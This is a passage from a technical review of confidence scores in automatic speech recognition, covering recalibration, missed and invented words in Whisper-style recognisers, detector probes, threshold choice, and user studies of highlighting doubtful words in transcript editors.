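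A customer who gets only a score from a commercial service needs reference transcripts to recalibrate it. Without any, the safest course is to treat the scores as a rough ranking. With some, Platt scaling or isotonic regression can turn the scores into usable probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples helped a lot when language models answered mathematical questions. Speech needs more, since 50 words with an 8% error rate contain only about four mistakes. An hour of conversation has roughly 9,000 words and would contain about 700 mistakes at that rate, which should be enough for Platt scaling if the hour includes many speakers. Isotonic regression can more easily fit chance patterns, so it is better suited to several hours of speech. The customer should repeat the fit when the provider changes its model.

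Recalibration won't help a customer whose main problem is that the service gives high scores to too many errors. Running a separate scoring model, such as a retrained Whisper, on the audio and the transcript is more promising, but it requires extra computing.

With **a few hours of labelled speech and access to token probabilities**, a fitted temperature, preferably with an entropy score, is a good first step because it can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. Laptev and Ginsburg's entropy scores require no training, but their values need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. A small classifier may find more errors. *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts* (Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf, 2026) used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs included each token's confidence and sudden drops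 between neighbouring tokens, and it consistently beat the paper's baseline. Jia and Van hamme's model is equally light but requires beam search, because if the recogniser always takes the most probable token, every rank is 1 and carries no information.

**If you have full access to the model and plenty of transcribed speech**, a confidence model that uses hidden states, audio and several candidate transcripts has the best chance of finding errors that softmax scores miss. It makes sense to train it on varied speech, including recordings like those it will score, then recalibrate its output on a separate set. If human transcripts of the target speech are scarce, the recogniser's own transcripts can supply extra training labels, and the few human ones are best kept for recalibration and testing.

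In all three cases, the plain softmax score or the provider's original score belongs in the final test.

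## Errors that word scores miss: dropped words and invented text

Recalibration and confidence models can improve the scores of words in a transcript, but a word that the recogniser left out has no score. Hallucinations, which are fluent text with no basis in the audio, do have scores, but these can be as high as those of correct words.

### Dropped words

Suppose a doctor says "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" and the recogniser drops the "not":

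| Spoken | the | patient | is | not | allergic | to | penicillin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | patient | is | – | allergic | to | penicillin |
| Score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | none | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The doctor said all six words in the output, so their high scores are justified. The average score is 0.98, and a program that marks words below 0.90 marks nothing, even though the omission reverses the meaning of the sentence.

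The score of "allergic" shows only how likely that word was, given the audio and the text so far. If the recogniser had split its probability between "not" and "allergic", that score might have dropped to 0.55 and alerted an editor. But a short, unstressed word may never get much probability. In a CTC model or a transducer, the only sign of it may be in the probabilities of the blank symbols, which word scores usually leave out.

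Dropped words made up about 2% of the word pairs in Kuhn and colleagues' comparison of nine recognisers, but they are far more common in transcripts of some other recordings. *CAST* (2026), which describes a captioning system for television, reports that WhisperX dropped between 68 and 153 words per 1,000 on three public collections of long recordings. Dropped words were the most common error on all three. Some were probably harmless repetitions or false starts, which Whisper tends to leave out. Missing words that matter take longer to fix than extra words, because an editor has to listen to the audio to recover them but can often delete an extra word on sight.

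Software that works only from the text can't do much about dropped words either. *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (2026) tested a program that corrects transcripts without the audio. The program cut the error rate from 0.49 to 0.37 on sentences with inserted words, but only from 0.73 to 0.71 on sentences with dropped words.

### Predicting where words are missing

The empty entries in word confusion networks can help detect some dropped words. If a slot has "not" at 0.35 and the empty entry at 0.65, the recogniser outputs no word there, but software can still mark the gap as doubtful. This works only if the recogniser produces a lattice and at least one path through it has a word at that point. For other cases, researchers have trained separate models to predict missing words.

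*Confidence Estimation and Deletion Prediction Using Bidirectional Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ragni, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that estimated whether each word was right and whether another word was missing after it. It was tested on phone conversations in Georgian, Tagalog and Swahili, using recognisers that had lattices. Its inputs included the word's original score, its duration, how well it fitted the preceding words and the length of the pauses around it. The AUC was 0.73–0.74 for detecting missing words and 0.83–0.85 for telling right words from wrong ones.

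The same researchers found that transcripts with very high scores can be especially incomplete. Every type of error became less common as they selected transcripts with higher average scores, up to about 0.8, but above that dropped words became more common again. This matters when developers train a new recogniser on the highest-scoring transcripts. In a test on Swahili broadcasts, such training lowered the WER from 43.7% to 42.0%, but the share of dropped words rose from 19.0% to 25.5%. Reducing the scores of transcripts with suspected gaps brought that share down to 23.7%.

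Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence...*, extended Google's word-level confidence model to predict how many words are missing from each gap between words. On voice searches, this slightly reduced the typical error in estimates of a transcript's accuracy, from 0.226 to 0.216, but hardly changed the AUC of the word scores. The paper does not report how often the model found the right gap, but it gives an example of how the model can help. In a synthetic recording of an address, the recogniser dropped "upsal" and wrote "absolut" instead of "at". The original model gave "absolut" a score of 0.62, while a version also trained to predict missing words and whether the whole transcript was right gave it 0.24.

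A recogniser can also drop part of a word, writing "go morning" for "good morning". The token "go" matches the first token of "good", so a confidence model trained on token labels learns to treat it as correct. Wang and colleagues avoid this by training on word labels. They label every token of a wrong word as wrong, which also gives the model more examples of errors.

More recent detectors search the audio for words missing from the transcript. In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find moments when someone was speaking but the recogniser output nothing. To create training examples, they damaged clean recordings with noise, echo and gaps, then looked for words that the recogniser transcribed from the clean version but dropped from the damaged one.

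On damaged recordings of financial calls, the detector found 45% of the missing words overall. It found 63% when parts of the audio had been cut out, but only about 21% when the recording had an echo. It did worse on other kinds of speech, finding 23% of the missing words on GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts, audiobooks and online videos, and 2.5% on newspaper text read aloud.

Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, designed a detector for live transcription that asks the speaker to repeat doubtful passages. For each token, it estimates the probability that the token is wrong or that a word is missing just before it. One of its inputs is the audio that a transducer processed without outputting anything before the next token, which is where a dropped word would be.

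They tested it on meetings recorded with distant microphones, counting only errors that the recogniser didn't make on a close-microphone recording of the same speech. With the threshold set so that 70% of the marked tokens were errors, the detector found 33% of all errors. A version of Qiu and colleagues' model found 25%, and Laptev and Ginsburg's entropy score found 4%. When 50% of the marked tokens were errors, the detector found 62% and the version of Qiu and colleagues' model found 59%. These figures combine wrong and missing words, so they don't show how many of the missing words each method found.

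Deletion predictors can currently detect some dropped words, especially where the audio cuts out. The absence of a mark is only weak evidence that no words are missing.

### Why invented text can score well

If the audio contains no useful information, an attention decoder such as Whisper's can predict the next token only from the preceding text, and some phrases are very predictable.

Suppose a recording contains only the hum of a fan and Whisper outputs "thank you for watching", a common ending for online videos. The four words might have probabilities of 0.35, 0.97, 0.80 and 0.95. Only "thank" has a low probability, because many other words could have come first. Once the decoder has output "thank", it is almost certain to continue with "you", whether or not anyone is speaking. The same process can produce loops, since a phrase that has already appeared three times is likely to appear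 again.

A softmax probability measures how likely a token is relative to its alternatives and doesn't show how well the audio supports any of them. A model's reliance on earlier text seems to distort these scores. When Wang and colleagues hid some of that text from their transducer during training, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its unadjusted scores fell from 0.27 to 0.14.

A CTC model doesn't use its earlier output, so it should be less prone to this problem. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a CTC model and a transducer on about 10,000 recordings, most with added noise, echo or other damage. They flagged suspicious transcripts, nearly all for sharing no run of four words with the reference, and asked a language model which of these were fluent but off-topic. It picked out 1 of the CTC model's 185 flagged transcripts and 8 of the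 transducer's 116. Most of the others were ordinary mistakes in short sentences, where one wrong word can trigger the flag. A check of unflagged transcripts suggests the transducer produced about 36 fluent but off-topic transcripts in total, well under 1% of its output. The two models had different training data, so their design may not explain the difference.

One of the eight replaced "dinosaur" with "diamond sword". The words sound somewhat alike, which shows that invented text can be hard to distinguish from a bad mishearing.

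### How often recognisers invent text

In the best-known early measurement of invented text, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained text that the speaker had not said. These inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, and roughly 38% of them were potentially harmful. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) summarises these results.

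*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) presents the first public collection of invented text marked by hand in transcripts of real, unaltered speech. The researchers ran seven recognisers on 119 hours of company earnings calls, using four versions of Whisper and three NVIDIA models, one of them a transducer. They selected the segments on which the recognisers disagreed most, because these were likely to contain invented text. Two annotators listened to each segment and marked any text that did not correspond to the sounds in the audio, and a third settled disagreements.

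The recognisers invented text in 21% to 44% of the 3,611 segments the researchers kept. These rates don't show how often recognisers invent text in normal use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult segments. They also counted inventions as small as one word, which helps explain why the transducer's rate of 34% is so much higher than the rate Sayed and colleagues found.

Many of the inventions are easy to overlook. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent inventions, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", made up 55% of its total. Some inventions appeared in segments with a WER of only 6.25%, equivalent to one error in 16 words, so an otherwise accurate transcript can contain invented text. Short inventions can still be harmful. GPT-4o mini rated the severity of the inventions and judged that more than a quarter seriously changed the meaning, even for the recognisers with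 the mildest inventions.

### Whisper's built-in filters

Whisper calculates three values for each segment of audio, which many products use to reject bad transcripts:

- The average log-probability is the mean of the logarithms of the token probabilities. A value below −1, equivalent to a typical token probability of 0.37, counts as too uncertain.
- The compression ratio is the size of the text divided by its size after file compression. Repeated phrases compress well, so a value above 2.4 suggests a loop.
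- The no-speech probability is what the decoder gives to a special token meaning that nobody is speaking. A value above 0.6 suggests that the segment should be blank.

If either of the first two values is out of range, Whisper retries the segment, choosing its tokens partly at random. This can break a loop or replace a very uncertain transcript. But the invented "thank you for watching" has an average log-probability of about −0.34, well within range, and contains no repetition, so it passes both checks. Even a high no-speech probability may not remove it, because OpenAI's software keeps the text if its average log-probability is high enough.

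Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the three values to detect text invented by Whisper large-v3 in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, a companion study to *HALAS*. Its F1 was only 23.6%. The accuracy figures suggest that about 15% of the test segments contained invented text, so marking every segment would give an F1 of about 26%.

The no-speech filter also performs poorly on recordings without speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran Whisper large-v3 on three collections of sounds such as animals, traffic and machinery. With the default threshold, it produced text for 21%, 44% and 76% of the clips. For example, it transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you" and a rooster's crowing as "i'm the best".

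For Whisper large-v3, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average only from 47% to 46%. A lower threshold can help more with other versions. For the medium-sized Whisper, a threshold of 0.4 cut the rate from 29% to 13% but raised the share of real speech rejected to 0.8%. Deleting phrases that Whisper often invents reduced the large-v3 average only to 44%, and it can also remove a genuine "thank you".

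A separate voice detector worked much better. WhisperX uses one to remove stretches without speech before transcription, and it wrote text for only 5% of the clips on average. It also made fewer errors than plain Whisper on audiobooks. However, a voice detector can't catch words that the recogniser invents while someone is speaking, and if it is too strict, it removes quiet speech. The system in *CAST*, which used a more permissive detector than WhisperX, dropped about 11 fewer words per 1,000 on the three public collections but inserted 3 to 7 more. Developers therefore have to decide whether dropped or inserted words are worse for their users.

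### Detectors that look inside the recogniser

A network's intermediate values may contain signs of errors that its final probabilities don't show. Each of the 32 layers in Whisper large-v3's decoder produces a long list of these values at every step. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from these lists whether a segment contains invented text.

Barański and colleagues tested an existing probe that uses one layer at the end of the segment, then extended it to three layers. Jasiński and colleagues used the whole sequence of steps. The table shows the results for Whisper large-v3 on the hand-marked earnings calls.

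| Detector | Needs a reference transcript | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper's three filter values | No | 23.6% | Jasiński and colleagues |
| Features of the text, such as fluency and speaking rate | No | 37.7% | Jasiński and colleagues |
| Probe at the end of the segment, one layer | No | 53.1% | Barański and colleagues |
| Probe at the end of the segment, three layers | No | 56.1% | Barański and colleagues |
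| Probe of every step | No | 62.1% | Jasiński and colleagues |
| Features of the text and comparison with the reference | Yes | 62.8% | Jasiński and colleagues |
| Probe of every step combined with the reference comparison | Yes | 68.3% | Jasiński and colleagues |

The best probe doesn't use a reference transcript, but it did almost as well as the text-based detector, which does. The combined detector has the highest F1, but it also needs a reference transcript, so it can't check new recordings that don't have one.

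The probe of every step found 67% of the segments that contained invented text, and 58% of the segments it marked did contain some. This is useful for choosing which passages to replay, but the probe marks whole segments rather than the invented words. It also requires access to the recogniser's internal calculations, which customers of commercial services don't have. Three kinds of detector, including one based on a language model, all missed the same 12% of inventions, nearly all of which were single short words such as "was" or "the".

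Another approach uses attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each part of the audio as it writes each token. In a correct transcript, the weight usually moves steadily through the recording. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov show an example in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) where the weight stays near the beginning of the audio while the model invents text. They studied two speech language models, which accept audio as input. They trained a classifier on patterns in the attention maps and compared it with two simple scores based on token probabilities, mean entropy and perplexity.

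The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for one version of the classifier and for the better of the two simple scores. The classifier was trained on European Parliament speeches.

| Model | Test recordings | Probability-based score | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-Audio | European Parliament | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Voxtral-3B | European Parliament | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2-Audio | Phone calls | 0.69 | 0.59 |
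| Voxtral-3B | Phone calls | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Attention maps were clearly better on the parliamentary speeches, but on the noisier phone calls they were worse for one model and about equal for the other. For Qwen-2-Audio, the classifier's threshold also did not transfer well to the phone calls. The classifier marked 79% of those transcripts as hallucinations, although only about 21% had that label.

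The labels probably favour the simple scores on phone calls. The researchers labelled most transcripts automatically, using a rule that combined the WER with a measure of changed meaning. In noisy speech, this rule can label a badly misheard sentence as a hallucination, and low token probabilities are good at finding misheard sentences. When the researchers compared the rule with human judgements, the transcripts it labelled as hallucinations almost always were, but it missed more than half of the real ones. Subtle inventions are therefore probably underrepresented in the test.

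### When software rewrites the transcript

Many products pass the transcript to a language model that removes fillers, improves the grammar or corrects likely mistakes. After these edits, the recogniser's scores no longer match the words on the screen. For example, the recogniser might write "good monkey" with scores of 0.62 and 0.41, and the language model might change it to "Gurmukhi". The new word may be right, but it has no score. If the software copies the old scores across by position, "Gurmukhi" gets the score of "good", and every later word gets the score of the word before it.

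The language model's own token probabilities don't show whether the speaker said a word. The model has only the text, so it can only estimate how well the word fits the sentence. Rewriting can also make errors harder to notice, because a reader who would have questioned "good monkey" may accept a smoother phrase that is just as wrong.

Parashar and colleagues warn that a language model can insert words the speaker never said, and recommend marking the corrected passages. In their system, the language model can change only the passage the speaker repeated, so the words outside it could keep their scores. If a model is allowed to change more of the text, software can align the new text with the old, keep the scores of unchanged words and mark everything else as edited.

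A more thorough solution is to score the final text against the audio. Aggarwal and colleagues' retrained Whisper could in principle do this, since it accepts any transcript. But it was trained on recognisers' errors, and a language model may make different ones, so it would first need testing on rewritten text.

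## How to choose a threshold and mark doubtful words

The best threshold for marking doubtful words depends on how long a check takes and how much harm a missed error does, so it differs between users and kinds of words. How the program displays the marks affects how quickly an editor can act on them.

### Weighing the check against the error

Checking a word is worthwhile if

chance that the word is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

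Suppose an editor needs 2 seconds to check a word, and each error caught saves 60 seconds of later work. Dividing 2 by 60 gives 0.033, so the program should mark every word with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. If the scores are calibrated, those are the words that score below 0.967.

Two seconds is a realistic time for checking a word. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues, in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, timed nine people correcting automatic transcripts of TED talks. They estimated that checking and moving through the text took 1.8 to 1.9 seconds per word, typing a word took another 3.9 seconds, and a difficult word added about one second more. Subtracting the time it takes to fix an error lowers the value of catching it from 60 to about 55 seconds, which raises the limit from 3.3% to 3.6%.

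Poor calibration can put the threshold in the wrong place. In the earlier 1,000-word example, 900 words scored 0.98, but only 96% were right. If the score were accurate, checking one of these words would save 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 seconds on average. That is less than the check takes, so the program leaves all 900 unmarked. The true saving is 2.4 seconds, which is more than the check takes, so the program should have marked them.

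The mistake does less harm than one might expect. Checking the 100 low-scoring words takes 200 seconds and saves 3,000, because half of them are wrong. Checking the other 900 takes 1,800 seconds and saves 2,160. Nearly 90% of the net gain comes from the first 100 words, so an editor who is short of time can stop there. If the rule marks almost every word, the marks are pointless, and the editor can play the recording straight through instead. That takes about 0.4 seconds per word rather than 2, but the editor will miss some errors.

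Editors also miss errors in the words they do check. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for this in a rule for scanned documents that works equally well for speech. A check is worthwhile if

chance of being right < 1 − r − c / L

where r is the chance that an item is still wrong after the check, c is the cost of checking and L is the loss from an error. If r is 1%, the threshold in the example drops from 0.967 to 0.957. Lonkar also limits the share of items sent for review to what the reviewers can handle.

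### Why a threshold can't be copied

A threshold that works for one service may not work for another, even if their average scores are similar. In the nine-system comparison, AssemblyAI's scores averaged 0.92 and Google's averaged 0.94, but the best threshold was 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google.

A threshold doesn't even transfer reliably between transcripts from the same recogniser. For their correction experiment, Kuhn and colleagues chose three German Whisper transcripts with similar error rates, between 5.5% and 6.3%. A threshold of 0.99 marked 13% of the words in one and 21% in another. Lower thresholds, chosen separately for each transcript and between 0.70 and 0.88, marked about 4%. Participants rated the number of marks on a scale from 1 (far too few) to 7 (far too many), with 4 as the ideal, and gave the lower thresholds an average of 4.2 and the 0.99 threshold 5.3.

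Some products let the user choose the threshold. Echo360, which makes software for lecture videos, has a slider for this in its transcript editor, set by default to the transcript's average score. This default adjusts to the recogniser, but it isn't always a good threshold. In the nine-system comparison, the average score would have matched the best threshold for Google but been far too high for AssemblyAI.

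Echo360 also suggests lowering the threshold for speakers with a strong foreign accent, to reduce the number of underlined words. This makes sense as a first pass to find terms that the recogniser keeps getting wrong, and Echo360 recommends raising the threshold again afterwards. Leaving it low would be a mistake, because a word with a 10% chance of being wrong is equally worth checking however many similar words the transcript contains.

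**Marking a fixed share of words** is the simplest alternative to a copied threshold. The program sorts the words by score and marks, say, the lowest 5%. This needs no reference transcript or calibration, only scores that rank words reasonably well. It also makes the amount of checking predictable. An hour of speech has about 9,000 words, so the program marks about 450, which take about 15 minutes to check.

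Marking the lowest-scoring 5% of words in every transcript marks the same share of words whether the transcript is good or bad. If only 1% of the words are wrong, at least four out of five marks are false alarms. If 20% are wrong, the marks can catch at most a quarter of the errors. Ranking the words of a whole batch of recordings together can help, because recordings with lower scores then get more marks. In live transcription, the full set of words isn't available to rank, so the program has to use a threshold from earlier speech.

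**Tuning on a local sample** takes more work but lets the user decide how many errors to accept. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) describes a method for machine translation that can be adapted to transcripts:

1. Label the output words for recordings that resemble the ones to be marked, as in a test of the scores.
2. Decide how many wrong words may stay unmarked. With 9,000 words and a limit of 2%, that is 180.
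3. Find the lowest threshold that leaves no more than 180 wrong words unmarked.
4. Count the words below it. If there are 1,500, the editor will have to check about 17% of each transcript.

The method assumes that the editor corrects every marked error. It also requires someone to transcribe an hour of speech carefully, test the threshold on a second set of recordings, and repeat the work when the provider changes its model. That is worthwhile for a hospital or a broadcaster with a steady flow of similar recordings. For a single interview, marking a fixed share of the words makes more sense.

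### Which errors matter

So far, the calculation has given every error the same weight, as the word error rate (WER) does. But recognisers with similar WERs can differ in how often they get important details right. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports results for two recognisers on 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 values that software would need exactly, such as commands, phone numbers and file paths. Both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper large-v3 got 87.3% of the values right and NVIDIA's Parakeet only 78.8%.

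The two error rates are similar only under the leaderboard's scoring. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the test, accepts numbers written as either words or digits. Under that scoring, WER is 5.8% for Whisper and 9.3% for Parakeet. The paper also found that WER is a poor guide to exact values. Across 19 systems, the correlation between the two was only −0.28, where −1 would mean that fewer word errors always went with more correct values. The system with the lowest WER came twelfth on exact values. The speakers read invented scripts in a deliberate dictation style, so the results may differ for ordinary conversation.

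In one set of meeting transcripts analysed in *OSynth* (2026), about two thirds of the differences from the reference involved names, numbers, dates or technical terms.

A mark on a name or number is therefore usually worth more than one on "the". With a two-second check, the cost rule gives very different thresholds:

| Value of catching the error | Example | Mark if the chance of error exceeds | Threshold for calibrated scores |
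|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | "the" for "a" | 40% | 0.60 |
| 60 seconds | wrong name in meeting notes | 3.3% | 0.967 |
| 10 minutes | wrong drug in a patient's record | 0.33% | 0.997 |

The last threshold is hardly usable because almost nobody could verify it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.33% of high-scoring drug names are wrong, a tester would need to check about 900 of them without finding an error, according to a formula in Lonkar's paper. The tester would need more if many came from the same few speakers. Marking every drug name, whatever its score, is safer.

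Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, calculated thresholds for a spoken dialogue system that gave walking directions in a virtual city. The calculation used measurements of how many extra syllables the user and the system had to speak after a mistake. Mishearing "two" in "I can see a two storey building" added about 11 syllables, while mishearing "ATM" in "I want to go to an ATM" added about 262. Under Skantze's formulas, the system should accept "two" without asking the user to confirm it if the word is at least 71% likely to be right, but "ATM" only at about 96%. Skantze had not yet tested these thresholds with users.

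A transcript editor could apply the same idea by using a higher threshold for numbers, negations and words on a list of names or drugs. But the software may not identify an important word that has been transcribed wrongly. If "Gurmukhi" has become "good monkey", the program applies the ordinary threshold to both words. Scores may also fail to reveal errors in punctuation and symbols. If a speaker dictates the command option "--dry-run" and the recogniser writes "dry run", both words are right and may score highly, but the command won't work. In their test, Baumgartner and colleagues found that web addresses, commands and file paths were the hardest values to transcribe, with the typical system getting only about half of them right. They recommend confirming such values character by character, and checking automatically that amounts and units make sense.

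### Underlines, shading and opacity

Kuhn and colleagues' experiment used a wavy red underline, based partly on what deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers had preferred in captions. It is familiar from spellcheckers, stands out without relying on colour alone and does not shift the text. But a plain underline looks the same whether a word scored 0.10 or 0.69.

Shading can show how doubtful each word is. Vertanen and Kristensson used a red underline that became more intense as the score fell, so an editor could start with the reddest words. Above 0.9 the underline was almost too pale to see, so the design still had a threshold in practice. An overconfident recogniser gives many wrong words scores above 0.9, and these would look unmarked. Designers can avoid this by basing the colour on recalibrated scores or on a word's rank within the transcript.

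Sperber and colleagues instead coloured the words themselves, from black for high scores to red for low ones. Other designers have varied the size or opacity of the text, but fading a doubtful word makes it harder to read when the editor needs to look at it closely. Varying the opacity of an underline keeps the word readable.

None of these three studies compared a plain underline to shading, and none found that the marks clearly improved correction overall, so the choice between the two styles depends on accessibility and people's preferences.

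### Moving through the marks

Endo, Ward and Terada (2002), in *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, proposed an editor that highlights suspect words and has a command to move the cursor to the next one. They report only that "simple experiments" suggest these functions can be valuable. The cost rule gives a better reason to include the command. If it cuts a check from two seconds to one, a word becomes worth checking at a 1.7% chance of error instead of 3.3%. However, someone who jumps from mark to mark may not read the words in between.

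For long recordings, an overview can show where to start. Ha, Lim and colleagues (2024) built one into ConFides, a transcript editor they developed with US intelligence analysts. A strip above the text has a rectangle for each segment of speech, wider for longer segments and fainter for lower average scores. Clicking a rectangle plays the audio. In the transcript, the opacity of each word's underline reflects the word's score, and pointing at the word shows the number.

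In a demonstration of ConFides, an analyst examines a secret 90-minute White House recording from the Nixon years, in which the speakers discuss two pandas that China gave to the United States. "Pandas" appears only twice in the transcript, and the first instance has a confidence score of 52% in a segment that averages 80%. The analyst plays that segment and finds that the recogniser also transcribed "pandas" as "pan" and "panther".

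The example also shows that high scores don't guarantee that a transcript makes the speakers' meaning clear. The transcript names four cities as possible homes for the pandas, with scores between 93% and 100%. The words are right, but the analyst notices some odd grammar, listens to the audio and learns that the speakers had settled on the National Zoo in Washington. Ha and colleagues had not yet tested whether ConFides helps analysts work faster or more accurately. Since averages can hide a doubtful word, an overview should probably also show the lowest score or the number of marked words.

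### Missing words and alternatives

To mark possible missing words, Vertanen and Kristensson put underlined gaps in the text. Each gap's width in pixels was 1 + 15 × (1 − c), where c is the recogniser's confidence that nobody said a word there. A gap with a confidence of 0.65 is about 6 pixels wide, and one with 0.20 is 13, so the less certain gaps are easier to click.

An editor can also show a list of alternatives when the user clicks on a word. This saves typing, especially on a phone, but only if the list contains the right word. Sperber and colleagues left out such lists because earlier research had found that the lists contained the right word for only a third of errors in English, and that users sometimes picked a poor option when it was missing. In *Choosing Useful Word Alternates for Automatic Speech Recognition Correction Interfaces*, Harwath, Gruenstein and McGraw (2014) trained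 a model to predict which alternatives would be useful, which made the lists much shorter.

People may like the lists more than their accuracy justifies. *Speech Error Correction*, a study of dictation on tablet computers, describes users' satisfaction as surprising because the list was "not a terribly accurate error correction method". When the list did not contain the right word, users tended to dictate the text again.

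Echo360 recommends search and replace for terms that the recogniser keeps getting wrong, while ConFides deliberately omits this function so that analysts listen to the audio before they change anything. Search and replace is much faster for an unusual name, but it can repeat a wrong guess throughout the transcript.

Marks can also disappear too early. When a user changes one word in Echo360's editor, the software deletes the scores for the whole line and treats every word in it as correct, so any other doubtful words in the line lose their underlines. Removing the mark only from the word the user has changed or confirmed would be safer.

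An editor can use sound to mark doubtful words for people who are blind or have low vision. Nowrin and Vertanen had a computer read transcripts aloud and slow down where the recogniser's confidence was low, which increased participants' ability to detect errors by a relative 12%.

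## What highlighting does for people who correct transcripts

In most experiments so far, people whose transcripts had doubtful words highlighted corrected about as many errors as people who saw plain text, and they were not reliably faster. The highlighting did affect which errors people noticed. In the experiment that examined this most closely, participants found more of the highlighted errors but seemed to overlook more of the others, so most of the benefit disappeared.

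### Finding mistakes in dictated text

Correcting a transcript means noticing errors and then fixing them, and highlighting helps mainly with the noticing. Vertanen and Kristensson designed their 2008 experiment to measure only the noticing. Sixteen people from a university campus read short newspaper passages aloud to a recogniser, which had a WER of 8.5%. The software then hid the passage and displayed the transcript, and the participants clicked on every mistake they could find. Because the software had the original text, it corrected a wrong word as soon as someone clicked on it. Each person checked 20 transcripts with red underlining and 20 without.

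| Measure | No underlining | Underlining | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 81% | 84% | 0.39 |
| Errors scored 0.9 or lower (visible underline) | 81% | 92% | 0.001 |
| Errors scored above 0.9 (no visible underline) | 82% | 71% | 0.085 |
| Time per transcript | 9.0 s | 9.7 s | 0.37 |
| Clicks on correct words, per person | 5.4 | 4.1 | 0.30 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if underlining had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and only the gain on visibly underlined errors meets that standard.

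The overall gain of three points is therefore not evidence that underlining helps, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points worse to 10 points better.

The gain on visibly underlined errors is fairly secure, with an interval of about 5 to 17 points. The loss on the other errors could be anywhere from zero to 24 points. The researchers also separated the two groups only after finding no overall benefit, to explain that result, and a comparison chosen at that stage is more likely to pick up a chance pattern.

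Without underlining, participants found 81% of the low-scoring errors and 82% of the high-scoring ones, so the underlining itself probably made the difference, not that low-scoring errors were easier to spot. Participants clicked on slightly fewer correct words when they had the underlining, although the researchers had worried that people would click on everything red to make the lines disappear. Eleven of the sixteen said they preferred the underlined version, but it had not made them measurably better at the task.

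### Correcting while the recording plays

The 36 participants in Kuhn and colleagues' experiment had the harder job of correcting three-minute transcripts of other people's speech while the recording played once. Each corrected one transcript without marks, one with light marking (about 4% of the words) and one with heavy marking (13–21%). The researchers told them that marked words could be right and unmarked words wrong.

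| Measure | No marks | Light marking | Heavy marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in WER | 47% | 48% | 45% |
| Odds of editing a marked error, relative to an unmarked one | – | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| How correct the marks seemed (1–7) | – | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| How useful the marks seemed (1–7) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Rating of the transcript's quality (1–7) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The three reductions in WER do not differ significantly (p = 0.77). Individual results varied by standard deviations of 14 to 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of several points in either direction.

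Light marking did draw people's attention. The odds that participants edited an error were 2.64 times higher if it was marked, which would mean, for example, that they edited 60% of the marked errors and 36% of the unmarked ones. This comparison is less direct than the one from 2008 because it compares different errors, and the marked ones may have been more obvious to begin with.

With heavy marking, the odds were only 1.31 times higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When up to a fifth of the words are underlined, the underlines no longer stand out. An editor who raises the threshold to catch more errors may therefore give each mark less attention.

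Participants did not find the marks very useful. They rated light marking 4.1 on a scale from 1 ("very irritating") to 7 ("very helpful"), which is almost exactly neutral. Of the sixteen people who commented on the marks, ten called them irritating and seven said they had ignored them after a while.

When asked which version they preferred, 18 people chose light marking, 16 chose no marking, 4 chose heavy marking, and 2 had no preference. These counts add up to 40 although only 36 people took part, so they can't be converted into percentages. They suggest that light marking was about as popular as none, and that few people wanted heavy marking.

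Marks may also be poorly suited to live correction. Someone who notices an underline two seconds after the word was spoken has to decide from memory whether the transcribed word is right while the recording keeps playing. Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be just as ineffective when editors can work at their own pace, but they did not test this.

### Speed and quality in other experiments

*Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces* (Suhm and Myers, 2001) reports an earlier test of correction speed. Fifteen people dictated newspaper sentences and corrected the result by speech and pen. In one version, the software highlighted likely errors and had a button that jumped to the next one. Participants corrected 4.1 words a minute with these features and 4.8 without them.

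This difference was not significant either, but the experiment could only have detected a difference of about 1.2 words a minute or more, a quarter of the normal speed. People probably spent most of the time respeaking or rewriting words, which highlighting can't speed up. The recogniser also got a quarter of the words wrong, and Vertanen and Kristensson suspect that at such a high error rate people ignore the highlighting and check everything.

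Sperber and colleagues measured both correction time and the quality of the corrected text. Their nine participants ranged from trained transcribers to online workers, and the passages they corrected had an average WER of 17.6%. They reduced it to 13.1% with plain text and 13.4% with colour-coded words. The difference was not significant, and the colours had a negligible effect on speed.

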